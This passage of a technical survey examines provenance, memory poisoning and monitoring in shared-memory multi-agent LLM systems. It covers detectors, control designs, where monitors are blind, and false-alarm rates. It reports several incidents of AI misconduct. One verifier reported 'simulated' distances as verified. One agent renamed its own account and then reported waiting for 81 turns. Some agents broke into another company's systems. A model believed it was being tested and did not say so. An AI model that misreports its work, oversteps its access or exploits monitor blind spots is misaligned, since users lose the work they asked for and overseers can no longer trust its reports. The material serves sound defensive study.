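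Summaries cause a different problem. Suppose a component condenses 30 entries into the sentence "All our supplier contracts end before April" and posts it as its own work. A search for "March" will not find the sentence, and if the component lists no sources, the chain of links ends there. A paraphrase can break the chain in the same way, because the new text may share no wording with the original.

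The scaffold can restore the chain of sources from its record of which entries it gave the component, but the number of linked entries then grows quickly. If 1% of entries are wrong, independently of one another, a summary of 30 entries has a 26% chance of resting on at least one wrong entry. A summary of 30 such summaries rests on 900 entries, so at least one is almost certain to be wrong. Linking each sentence of a summary to its own sources would limit false alarms.

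### Reads that leave no record

A log of reads is complete only if it covers every way that text reaches a component. In some agents, a component reads the store by calling a tool, so a log of tool calls includes the read. In others, the scaffold chooses entries and puts them straight into the prompt, as LbMAS does with its entire blackboard, and a log of tool calls misses these reads.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) measured how this limits detection. The detector used only the log of tool calls to look for agents acting on malicious entries in their memory. The warning sign was a memory read followed by an outgoing message or a shared document. When agents had to read memory through a tool, this sign appeared in all 289 harmful runs of the main control tests.

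In a direct comparison using GPT-4.1, the detector flagged all 39 harmful runs when the agent read entries through tool calls, and none of 57 when a retrieval program supplied the entries. In the second arrangement, the relevant text was not in any store the agent could query, so the sign the detector looks for could not have appeared. The second result therefore shows what such a log cannot contain, not how often detection would fail in practice.

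Even when the log included every read, the detector was not usable by itself, because harmless agents also look things up and then send messages. Across 13 models, it flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless runs. If 1% of runs were harmful, at most 3.85% of its alarms would be correct. Leong has withdrawn an earlier recommendation to use the detector as a first filter. Adding a check on the recipient's address did not solve the problem. That check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses, and the two checks together still flagged 45%.

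A scaffold can fix the blind spot by logging the entries that it supplies itself. Leong points out that common logging standards already have separate record types for retrieval and memory operations. Logging these entries would complete the "later readers" column, but it wouldn't reduce the false alarms.

### Tests on a live memory service

In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) describe MemClaw, a commercial memory service they built for groups of agents. They designed it to prevent four kinds of failure.

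| Failure | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized leakage | A support agent retrieves billing notes meant for finance agents | Scope: an entry is visible to one agent, a group, the whole customer account or a restricted list |
| Stale propagation | One agent updates a shipping address and another keeps using the old one | Propagation: rules determine which agents can see a new entry |
| Contradiction persistence | Two incompatible preferences both remain available | Time: a newer entry marks the older one as outdated |
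| Provenance collapse | A fact has no writer, source or date attached | Provenance: the service stores the writer, the source and the derivation history |

When an agent searches the store, the design first finds entries with a similar meaning, then removes those the agent isn't allowed to see, deals with outdated versions, attaches the provenance and ranks the remaining entries. Margalit and colleagues tested the running service in May 2026.

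| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct fetch of entries outside the agent's scope, using a key for the whole account | Returned 164 of 164 |
| Direct fetch of permitted entries | Returned 28 of 28 |
| Search for entries outside the agent's scope | Returned 72 of 164 |
| Search for permitted entries | Returned 24 of 28 |
| Tracing a chain of four entries back to its start | 50 of 50, all with the correct writers |
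| Search for new facts by agents in the same group | Found 117 of 120 |
| Search for new facts by agents in other groups | Found 0 of 80 |
| Time before a new fact was searchable | Median 0.83 seconds, over 8 facts |
| Contradictions resolved when the service accepted both entries | 90 of 90 |
| Contradictions resolved overall | 98 of 200 |
| Searches that returned both contradictory entries as current | 0 of 200 |
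| Time to write an entry | Median 1.84 seconds, but over 19 seconds for the slowest 1% |

The result in the first row was expected, because a key for the whole account is supposed to open everything in it. A smaller test revealed the real fault when an agent with its own key, but without permission to read other groups' entries, fetched one anyway. The service had correctly identified the agent, but the code for direct fetches checked only which customer it belonged to. After a fix the next day, the service refused all 36 direct fetches by agents without permission and allowed all 36 by agents with it.

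The retest covered only direct fetches, so it doesn't change the search result. Search returned 72 of 164 forbidden entries, which is poor and hard to reconcile with the 0 of 80 in the other search test. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often the service leaks.

The perfect score for tracing chains shows that the service keeps links and writers' names intact, but not that language models would supply the right links, because the test program wrote the link to each parent entry itself. The score also depended on slowing writes to 8 per second. In earlier runs, the service rejected writes above its limit of 10 per second, and some chains lost their later entries.

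The contradiction test exposed a conflict between two sensible rules. The service rejects near-duplicates on submission and checks for contradictions only after accepting an entry. But "the contract ends in March" and "the contract ends in May" are almost the same text, so the service can reject a correction as a duplicate before checking whether it contradicts an earlier entry. The service refused 206 of the 400 entries in this test. Many were exact duplicates, partly because the test program's wording varied little, so this rate is probably not typical. Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions first when an entry has a structured subject and value.

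Even when the rule works, it favors the newer entry, which may be wrong. A searcher that opened the old contract on 13 February would post the March date again, and the service would mark the correct May date as outdated. A developer could avoid this by comparing the versions of the sources rather than the times of the entries.

The people who built the service ran all of these tests. They used one customer account, so they could not check whether one customer can see another's entries, and they did not compare the service with other systems. They published the logs and the test program, so an outsider could repeat the work.

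### Checking changes before they count

PatchBoard puts its controls on writing. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBoard*, replaced conversation between components with small structured changes, called patches, to one shared record. Before the run, a model called the Architect designs the record for the task. It sets out the fields, the type of value each can hold, which components may read or change them, and which changes cause another component to run. A program called the kernel, which contains no language model, then handles every change in the same way:

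1. The kernel gives a component the part of the record it is allowed to read, shortened to fit a size limit.
2. The component proposes a patch, such as replacing the notice date with 10 February.
3. The kernel checks that the patch has the right form and touches only fields that this component may change.
4. It applies the patch to a temporary copy and checks that the copy still follows the record's rules.
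5. If everything passes, the copy becomes the new record. Otherwise the record stays as it was, and the log keeps the rejected patch with the reason.

A patch can also include a condition, for instance that the end date must still be March. If another component has changed the date, the kernel rejects the patch.

For each accepted patch, the log stores the patch, the component that produced it, the event that caused the component to run, and a short fingerprint of what the component was shown. Anyone with the starting record and the log can rebuild each later state without running the models again.

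The main test was ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a clean apple on the dining table. In one run, a component proposed putting the apple down before walking to the table. A second component marked the action as impossible, and the record gained a hint to go to the table first. The results table covers 630 runs of each system, all using the model Qwen-plus.

| System | Tasks completed | Tokens per completed task |
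|---|---|---|
| PatchBoard | 84.6% | 45,500 |
| Flock, a blackboard system | 61.6% | 64,200 |
| LangGraph, with a supervisor and three subagents | 30.8% | 368,300 |

The lead is large, but refusing bad changes may explain only part of it. When Zhang and colleagues removed one feature at a time, removing the limit on how much components read hurt the success rate about as much as removing the patches and the record's rules. The smallest limit they tried also worked best, so some of the gain seems to come from giving each component less to read.

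The checks used few tokens. In one typical run of 40,300 tokens, the extra instructions and record fragments took 600 tokens and designing the record took 2,800. Building the system takes more effort than running the checks. A badly designed record can also block useful work if its rules are too strict, or let components change things they shouldn't if its rules are too loose.

### A valid entry can still be false

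Zhang and colleagues also planted several kinds of faults, 200 of each. The table shows how often each kind got into the shared record, except for the last row, which shows how often the system stopped a run that was stuck in a loop.

| Fault | Plain blackboard | Structured blackboard | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed data | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong field or type | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Change without permission | 68% | 52% | 0% |
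| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |
| Run going in circles, stopped | 12% | 39% | 96% |

The kernel tests for exactly those faults, so one would hope for zeros. But rules about form and permission would not stop a false claim like the contract agent's March date, which is a valid date, in the right field, from a component with permission to write it.

A second test, with 240 questions that require combining facts from several documents, supports the same conclusion. The three systems gave correct answers about equally often, and Flock made the fewest unsupported claims. Zhang and colleagues warn that users may mistake a valid record for a correct one.

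Developers can replace some questions about whether a claim is true with questions that software can check. For example, the workspace could refuse any end date entered without a citation to a contract file, or with a citation to an outdated version. The second rule would have caught the March date, but it would have missed the error if someone had filed the old contract as the latest version, or if the searcher had misread the right file.

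### Tying authority to origin

A workspace can also accept an entry but restrict what components may do with it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a design in which software sets these restrictions when the entry is written, based on the channel the text came through. Information from the user or a trusted tool can justify consequential actions such as payments. An agent's own notes can inform its work, and text from an untrusted web page cannot justify any consequential action.

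The restriction on untrusted text also applies to every entry that draws on it, including summaries and the output of trusted tools that received it. The label doesn't depend on wording, so it still applies after a paraphrase that would get past a content check.

The restriction stays in place until two independent trusted sources, such as a company registry and a bank, confirm the value in question or the user approves the specific action. That approval works once and covers only the exact tool, value and amount the user saw.

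Louck compared this design with existing kinds of defense on eight frontier models. Some existing defenses let through up to 68% of the harmful actions, while this design blocked them all and still allowed the legitimate ones. A computer check of a small formal model, with three memory slots and at most two sessions, found no violation in its 3,270 reachable states.

The guarantee depends on the labels being right. If someone takes over a trusted tool, its output will still be labeled as trusted, which is one reason for requiring two confirmations. Louck also doesn't study memory shared between agents, so while the same labels would make sense in a shared workspace, these results don't show how well they would work there.

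The design would not have helped the contract agent, because the outdated contract came from the company's own folder and would have counted as trusted. The company could require two confirmations for every end date, whatever its origin. Two searchers that opened the same old file should count as one source, so the second confirmation would have to come from elsewhere, such as the supplier.

### Version checks

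With a version check, a component saving an entry submits the version number it read, and the store refuses the save if the entry's version has since changed. This prevents lost updates, since the second writer has to read the new version before trying again. But a language model may have spent minutes on the refused work, and if many components write to one large entry, they may have to start over repeatedly. Splitting the entry into smaller ones makes these conflicts less frequent.

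Before an email goes out, the scaffold should compare the current version of everything the sender relied on, including the sources behind the plan, with the versions in the record. Checking only the entry being saved isn't enough to prevent action on outdated information. If the searcher had posted a correction on 9 February, comparing everything would have stopped the notice on 10 February.

A version check can also pass just before the version becomes outdated. On the live cluster described earlier, an agent copied the faulty version just before it was repaired, so a version check would have allowed the copy. With a record of sources, software could have found and flagged the copy after the repair.

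### Append-only logs

An append-only log keeps old entries available to investigators, but only if nobody secretly alters it. Louck's design uses a hash chain to reveal such changes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and each record in the chain includes the hash of the one before. Changing an old record changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy stored in the next record. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so a copy of the latest one should be kept elsewhere. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust*, few of the systems it surveyed report any protection of this kind.

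Permanent logs also keep private information. Zhang and colleagues recommend limits on who can read them, rules for how long to keep them and a way to remove sensitive passages.

### Quarantine and rollback

Quarantining an entry means keeping it in the record but withholding it from components until someone has checked it. The provenance graph shows which entries to quarantine. For the March date, these would be entries 1, 3, 4 and 5. Quarantine is riskier when the software acts on disagreement alone, since the date that differs from the others may be correct. In that case, it is safer to hold the email until someone has looked at the contract.

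Rollback returns the store to an earlier state. The open-source memory system *Memoria* offers this in the style of version control for code, with snapshots, branches and rollback to any point in time. Rolling the contract agent's workspace back to 9:59 on 8 January would remove the March date, but also the supplier's address and everything else the components had posted since. Removing only the entries that depend on the date preserves more good work, if the links are complete.

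Neither kind of rollback changes anything outside the store. The supplier still has the email, and a component that keeps its own conversation history may still have the March date. After a rollback, the scaffold should restart any component that received a removed entry, which requires a record of which components read each entry. The scaffold should also log the rollback, or investigators will later find a notice with no plan to explain it.

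### Tencent's Team Memory

Companies are already releasing shared memory without a settled way to correct it. In August 2026, the Chinese technology company Tencent launched Team Memory as part of an open-source project for AI agents. *Tencent Cloud Open Sources TencentDB Agent Memory v2.0* (Open Source For You) dates the stable release to 3 August, while *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) calls Team Memory a beta.

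Team Memory stores past conversations, procedures taken from completed work, documents as linked pages, and an index of the team's code. An item can be private, open to the team, restricted to certain users or agents, or assigned to a single agent. New items are private until someone chooses to share them.

These controls determine who may read an item. But Kerner found nothing in the documentation about how to correct or expire a fact that other agents had already read and reused, or about what happens when two agents' memories conflict. Developers raised both points within hours of the launch. One asked whose version takes precedence when two teammates' agents have written contradictory facts about the same code.

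Tencent Cloud's later announcement, *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (13 August 2026), describes a console where users can review items and see each item's source, version and usage. It doesn't mention a procedure for correcting false facts. No report of one seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though the open-source project could have added one without announcing it.

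Tencent appears to have much of the necessary data. If the usage history records which agents read each version, software could find every agent that read a fact before it was corrected. Someone would still have to decide who may declare a fact wrong, whether the agents that read it get a warning or must redo their work, and what happens to the procedures and documents that repeat it.

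## What can a monitor see from each position, and what does it miss?

A workspace can reject an end date that has no source, but catching a wrong date with a respectable source requires judging the content. A live monitor can do this during the run. Its position determines what it can read and how much time is left to act. A monitor on the contract searcher's reasoning might have caught the March date a month before the notice went out, but it would have had to pick that moment out of everything the components thought and wrote. A monitor on outgoing email would have had only one message to judge, but that message looked fine.

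| Position | What a monitor sees | What it misses | Cost | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Doubts and choices behind an entry | Thinking that the model doesn't put into words | High, since every component produces a lot of text | The most |
| Writes | Each new entry | Plausible errors, and conflicts with entries it doesn't have | One check per entry | Before the entry spreads |
| Stored entries | Contradictions between entries | Facts that nobody posted | Grows quickly with the number of comparisons | Often after a component has read the entry |
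| Scheduler | Loops, stalls and skipped steps | False content | Low | Before the next step |
| Reads | Everything a component is about to use | Whatever the scaffold left out | One check per reader, so several per entry | Before the reader acts |
| Outside actions | The email or payment itself | The reasons behind it, and errors that stay in the workspace | Low, since there are few actions | The last chance |

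No position covers influence that goes around it, as in He and Wu's looser models, which ignored the broadcast completely.

### Reasoning, written and unwritten

If the searcher found two versions of the contract and chose the first, a monitor reading its reasoning could stop the searcher before it posted anything. If the searcher opened only the old version, its reasoning would look sensible throughout.

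The early warning can be valuable. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its reasoning monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into another company's systems in July.

However, written reasoning may be getting less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

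*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to make those numbers readable. One model describes the activations in ordinary language, and a second model tries to reconstruct them from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not say so.

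Some tools translate a model's internal activity into text descriptions. Their training doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being true, so investigators need to confirm what they suggest by other means. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools in production, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. They also need access to the model's internals, which developers who rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

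Even a perfect reading of one component's internal state would not reveal what the team will do. In the two-bit example, component A's activations might reveal its bit before A writes it, but the email would still depend on B's bit.

### An inspector on every write

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested how much damage one faulty component does and how much of it an added checker can undo. They ran six existing systems, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on programming, math, translation and judging which of two texts was better. In some runs they rewrote one component's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, and in others they left the component unchanged and inserted errors into its messages.

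The damage depended on how the team was organized. Performance fell by an average of 23.7% when each component passed its work to the next in a line, by 10.5% when components exchanged messages as equals, and by 5.5% when a higher-level component received work from several others. Huang and colleagues think the last arrangement did best because the component at the top could compare several versions of the same answer.

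The order was the same with both models and both ways of adding faults, but the exact figures are less certain. The paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems, which are hard to reconcile with 5.5%. There were only two systems of each type, and two of the four non-hierarchical ones did only programming, the task that faults damaged most. A component at the top can also be faulty. In two of the systems, faults in the component that assigned the work lowered programming scores more than faults in the component that did it.

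Huang and colleagues then added two defenses. The "Challenger" is an instruction telling every component to question the messages it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra component that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds. The table shows programming scores for Self-collab, a system in which an analyst, a programmer and a tester work in a line.

| | No defense | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
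|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Faulty instructions | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Errors inserted into messages | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

The two defenses together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points lost to faulty instructions, or 96.4%, and 93% of the points lost to inserted errors. The paper's summary highlights the 96.4% figure, but it applies to one system and one kind of fault.

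Code is unusually easy to inspect, because a model can often find a bug by reading it. But if an entry says a contract ends in March when it really ends in May, a model can't find the error by reading the entry. Inspecting code can fail too. In one example, a component left a bug in place but added a comment saying the bug was fixed, and the comment misled all six systems into accepting the code.

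More obvious errors can also be easier to handle. In three of the systems, performance improved when the share of faulty lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, because the other components detected the problem and requested corrections. A developer who tests a monitor with obvious errors may therefore overestimate how well it will catch subtle ones.

These systems used direct messages. In a shared workspace, checking an entry once, when it is written, protects every later reader, but a wrong correction also reaches all of them.

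### Comparing what is already stored

Some errors show up only when a monitor compares two entries, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of entries. A workspace with 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs. If the entries concern 100 contracts, with ten entries each, comparing only entries about the same contract leaves 4,500 pairs. A monitor can feasibly check that many, but it will miss any conflict between entries about different contracts.

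In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined whether such comparisons could have revealed anything in failed runs. They had Claude read the full traces of 95 failed runs, 88 from the Who&When dataset, and record where the error entered each run, how it spread and whether anything in the trace contradicted it.

In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence against the error appeared before the failure. A component acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in a component's input but no component mentioned it, and in 19 a component acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the affected gyms as verified.

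The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run, and the visible failure came a median of about two-thirds of the run's length later, so a monitor would usually have had time to act. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that an independent model reading the unused evidence could have reached the problem in 74% of the runs, more than any other control they considered.

That 74% is an upper estimate. Nobody reran the systems with such a monitor in place. The researchers checked by hand the 11 runs in which Claude placed the start of the error later than the dataset's human labels did, but they report no systematic human check of Claude's annotations. The sample also contains only failed runs. Successful runs probably contain many contradictions too, such as an early guess that a component later corrected, so a monitor that flagged every contradiction would raise many false alarms.

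The contract agent belongs with the other 28%, since all its entries gave the same date.

### Detectors that work on the graph of exchanges

Another approach looks at who has influenced whom. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, built a detector for attacks in which someone plants false information or malicious instructions in a component's prompt, memory or tools. It works in four steps:

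1. After each round of conversation, it draws a graph with a point for every component and a link for every channel between two components.
2. It converts each component's output, and the messages along each link, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
3. A graph neural network updates each component's numbers using those of its neighbors, then estimates the probability that the component is under attack.
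4. If the probability is high, the detector cuts the component's outgoing links, so the others stop receiving its messages.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on labeled attacks against teams of eight, then used it on larger teams without retraining. The table shows the share of components behaving wrongly or maliciously after three rounds.

| Team size | No detector | G-Safeguard |
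|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.9% | 0% |
| 35 | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| 65 | 50.8% | 11.5% |
| 80 | 22.8% | 2.2% |

The detector was trained on data from teams running GPT-4o-mini and did not transfer as well to other models. In the GPT-4o-mini teams, it reduced the success rate of attacks through tools from 26–48% to about 3–4%. But in 6 of the 20 combinations of model and team shape, including all four with Claude 3.5 Haiku, these attacks succeeded more often with the detector than without it. In the star-shaped team running Haiku, for example, the rate rose from 16.7% to 25.0%.

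Labeled attacks are hard to collect, so *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) presents XG-Guard, a graph detector that needs no attack labels. G-Safeguard still gave the best protection overall in the paper's tests.

In a shared workspace, the scaffold would have to build the graph's links from its log of which components read whose entries. If every component reads the whole board, as in LbMAS, every point connects to every other and the graph's shape no longer helps the detector. The detector could still use the text, but would lose its main advantage over a monitor that only reads the entries.

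Cutting off a component also makes more sense for an attacker than for the contract searcher, which made one mistake among many correct entries. The cutoff comes late, since some components have already been compromised by the time the detector identifies an attacker, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

### The scheduler and the order of work

A monitor on the scheduler can count steps, spot repeated requests and check that a required component has run, all without understanding the entries. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the event log of a system with an orchestrator, a search agent and an execution agent to detect problems such as loops and wasted spending. *PrefixGuard* (2026) trains a monitor on past runs to warn of failure from the first part of a new run, while an operator can still step in. Past runs are a promising guide because,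 according to *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026), a given system often has only a few kinds of failure, and these tend to recur.

Anthropic uses such records in its Research feature, in which a lead Claude agent starts several subagents to search in parallel. *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) describes tracing the system fully in production and monitoring its decision patterns and the structure of its interactions. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes some of the faults in early versions, which started 50 subagents for simple questions and let agents distract each other with updates. Simple counts of subagents and updates would expose both faults but not a false date, because a run that relies on one can still have a normal pattern.

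Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a case from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A scheduler rule limiting turns without progress would have ended the wait, though it wouldn't have restored the account's name.

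Stopping a loop does not remove its cause. In the 95 failed runs, a component or tool flagged a problem 29 times, and 34 runs included a response, usually a retry or a new plan. None of the responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief, so the loop returned in another form.

A monitor at the scheduler is also well placed to notice faults in the scaffold itself. Wang, Wen and colleagues scanned the 58 Magentic-One logs in Who&When and found that the model provider's content filter had crashed the orchestrator in 26 of them. In 25 of those, the scaffold then printed a "final answer" that no component had produced. The dataset's human annotators attributed 21 of these 25 failures to a component other than the orchestrator, usually the web surfer. Attribution methods may therefore score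 well on these logs by blaming the wrong component.

### What a component is about to read

A monitor on reads is well placed to catch entries that are harmless separately but harmful together, because they may first be combined in a component's input. It can also stop a bad entry that is already in the store before the next component uses it.

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks messages before delivery. It adds each incoming message to a numerical model of the team and estimates how the message's effects would spread over several rounds. A separate network, trained only on normal runs, then tries to reconstruct the resulting state. If the reconstruction is poor, the state is unlike those in normal runs, and SAIGuard flags the message. It blocks flagged messages from outside the team. If someone has tampered with a message between two components, it asks the sender to rewrite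 the message and keeps both components in the team.

The table averages four kinds of attack on teams of eight.

| Defense | Attack success | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 63.8% |
| G-Safeguard | 17.4% | 79.5% |
| XG-Guard | 16.5% | 80.1% |
| SAIGuard | 5.4% | 89.8% |

The largest difference was for poisoned memory, where attacks succeeded 39.7% of the time against G-Safeguard and 3.4% against SAIGuard. Shi and colleagues attribute SAIGuard's advantage to acting before messages are delivered, and another of their results supports this. When they removed the simulation of how a message spreads, the detector's F1 score on poisoned memory fell only from 98.7% to about 96%, so most of these messages apparently looked abnormal even without the simulation.

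Their argument for simulating the whole team is weaker. In a pilot with six agents, an attack changed each agent's state by at most 3% but the combined state by 52%, which they present as evidence that small local changes add up. But averaging similar states could not produce a combined change above 3%. The 52% must depend on how they combined the states, so we can infer little from it about how much worse the team behaved.

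Anthropic has a monitor at this position in Claude Code's "auto mode", which lets the agent work without asking the user to approve every step. According to Claude Almanac's *auto mode*, a program scans tool results for hostile content before the agent receives them. If it finds any, it adds a warning instead of blocking the text.

A monitor on reads is limited by what the scaffold delivers. The contract agent's checker received only the plan, so a monitor reading the same input would have had no reason to object. Summaries also limit the monitor. In an example from Anthropic, a subagent processes a customer's whole order history and passes on 50 to 100 tokens. A monitor that reads only this summary can't check it against the history. According to BestHub's *Claude Code Auto Mode Eliminates Manual Approvals*, auto mode addresses this by reviewing all of a subagent's work when it finishes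 and attaching a warning to the result if malicious content misled the subagent.

### Outside actions

Auto mode also uses a classifier to check each tool call before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Backslash Security reports Anthropic's figures for an earlier version, which blocked 0.4% of legitimate actions and missed 17% of real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted.

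The classifier saves compute by working in two stages. Claude Almanac describes a fast first stage, which wrongly flags about 8.5% of harmless actions, and a second stage that examines the flagged actions more closely. Most actions therefore need only the first stage.

An email to the right supplier, based on an approved plan, would probably pass any such test. To find the problem, the monitor would need to trace the notice's sources back to the contract file, which is the checker's job.

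### How many alerts are real?

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful items and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The share of its alerts that are real is

real alerts / all alerts = 0.95H / (0.95H + 0.02N)

where H is the number of harmful items and N the number of harmless ones. The table applies this to two positions in the same system.

| | Writes | Outside actions |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 10,000 | 200 |
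| Harmful items | 10 | 5 |
| Harmful items caught | 9.5 | 4.75 |
| Harmless items flagged | 199.8 | 3.9 |
| Total alerts | 209.3 | 8.65 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 4.5% | 55% |

The monitor is equally accurate on writes and outside actions, but its alerts on outside actions are more reliable because 2.5% of those actions are harmful, compared with 0.1% of writes. For 55% of its alerts on writes to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.08%, or about 8 of the 9,990 harmless writes.

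However, the monitor on actions acts late. Five of the ten harmful entries led to no outside action, so it cannot catch them, and they stay in the workspace for later runs to use. When it does stop an action, the components may have built hours of work on the false entry, and someone still has to find where the error came from. A later check might catch a harmful entry that the write monitor missed, but no check follows the monitor on actions, so any harmful email it misses is sent.

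The same arithmetic explains why good test results can be misleading. Shi and colleagues report that 98.4% of SAIGuard's alerts on poisoned memory were correct in a test where they had attacked three of the eight agents. If three-eighths of the messages in that test were harmful, SAIGuard wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates and only one harmful message in a thousand, about 9% of its alerts would be correct.

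A lower false-alarm rate can be worth some missed cases. If a monitor had auto mode's rates, catching 83% of harmful actions and wrongly flagging 0.4% of harmless ones, 84% of its alerts on the 200 actions would be real. It would miss an average of 0.85 of the five harmful actions, compared with 0.25 for the monitor in the table.

### The load on human reviewers

If a person needs five minutes to check an alert, the 209 alerts on writes take more than 17 hours and the nine on actions take about 45 minutes. A company could pay for the 17 hours, but a reviewer who finds about 21 false alarms for every real one might well stop reading carefully.

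Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many requests stop paying close attention. According to Hyrax, a website that reported Anthropic's later figures, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and the classifier's rate did not change.

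If reviewers recognized real alerts at the same 13.6% rate, they would stop only about one of the ten harmful writes, even though the monitor flagged nearly all of them. They would probably do better, because an alert gives them a reason to be suspicious and an ordinary approval prompt doesn't, but that reason is weak when 95% of alerts are false.

People seem to take plans more seriously than permission prompts. Hyrax reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The gap suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they are good at finding mistakes in them, because many of the rejections may reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan.

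According to BestHub, auto mode returns to manual approval only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. This limits interruptions, but the user never gets to review a harmful action that the classifier misses.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

The 95% catch rate in the calculation applies only if the monitor is equally good at catching every kind of harmful write. That is unlikely if the monitor runs on the same base model as the components, because it may miss the same errors they do. Suppose half of the harmful writes come from shared blind spots, and the monitor misses all of those. It then catches 4.75 of the ten harmful writes instead of 9.5, and only 2.3% of its alerts flag harmful writes.

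A second monitor on the same model would not help much, because the two would share blind spots. If each monitor independently missed 5% of harmful items, only 0.25% would get past both. With the shared blind spots, about half would.

Using several different models helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models judge the same items and measured how often they made mistakes together. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

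effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A system that raised an alarm whenever the judges disagreed would have stayed silent on all 51.

Like the shared weaknesses described earlier, this overlap extends across companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of judge and found that the two kinds tended to make errors on the same items. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one judge of the other kind. Some of the overlap may come from the reference answers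 rather than the judges, because human raters also disagreed on some items.

Developers can estimate a monitor's catch rate by adding faults to runs and counting how many it finds. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that does this for existing systems and records the messages, tool calls and model calls around each fault. But planted faults tend to be easier to find than natural ones, and they are likely to leave out errors caused by shared blind spots. The test set should also include mistakes the components have made by themselves.

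Giving the monitor different information may help more than giving it a different model. A monitor that runs on the same model as the searcher but opens the current contract has a good chance of catching the March date, while a monitor from another company that reads only the plan has almost no chance.
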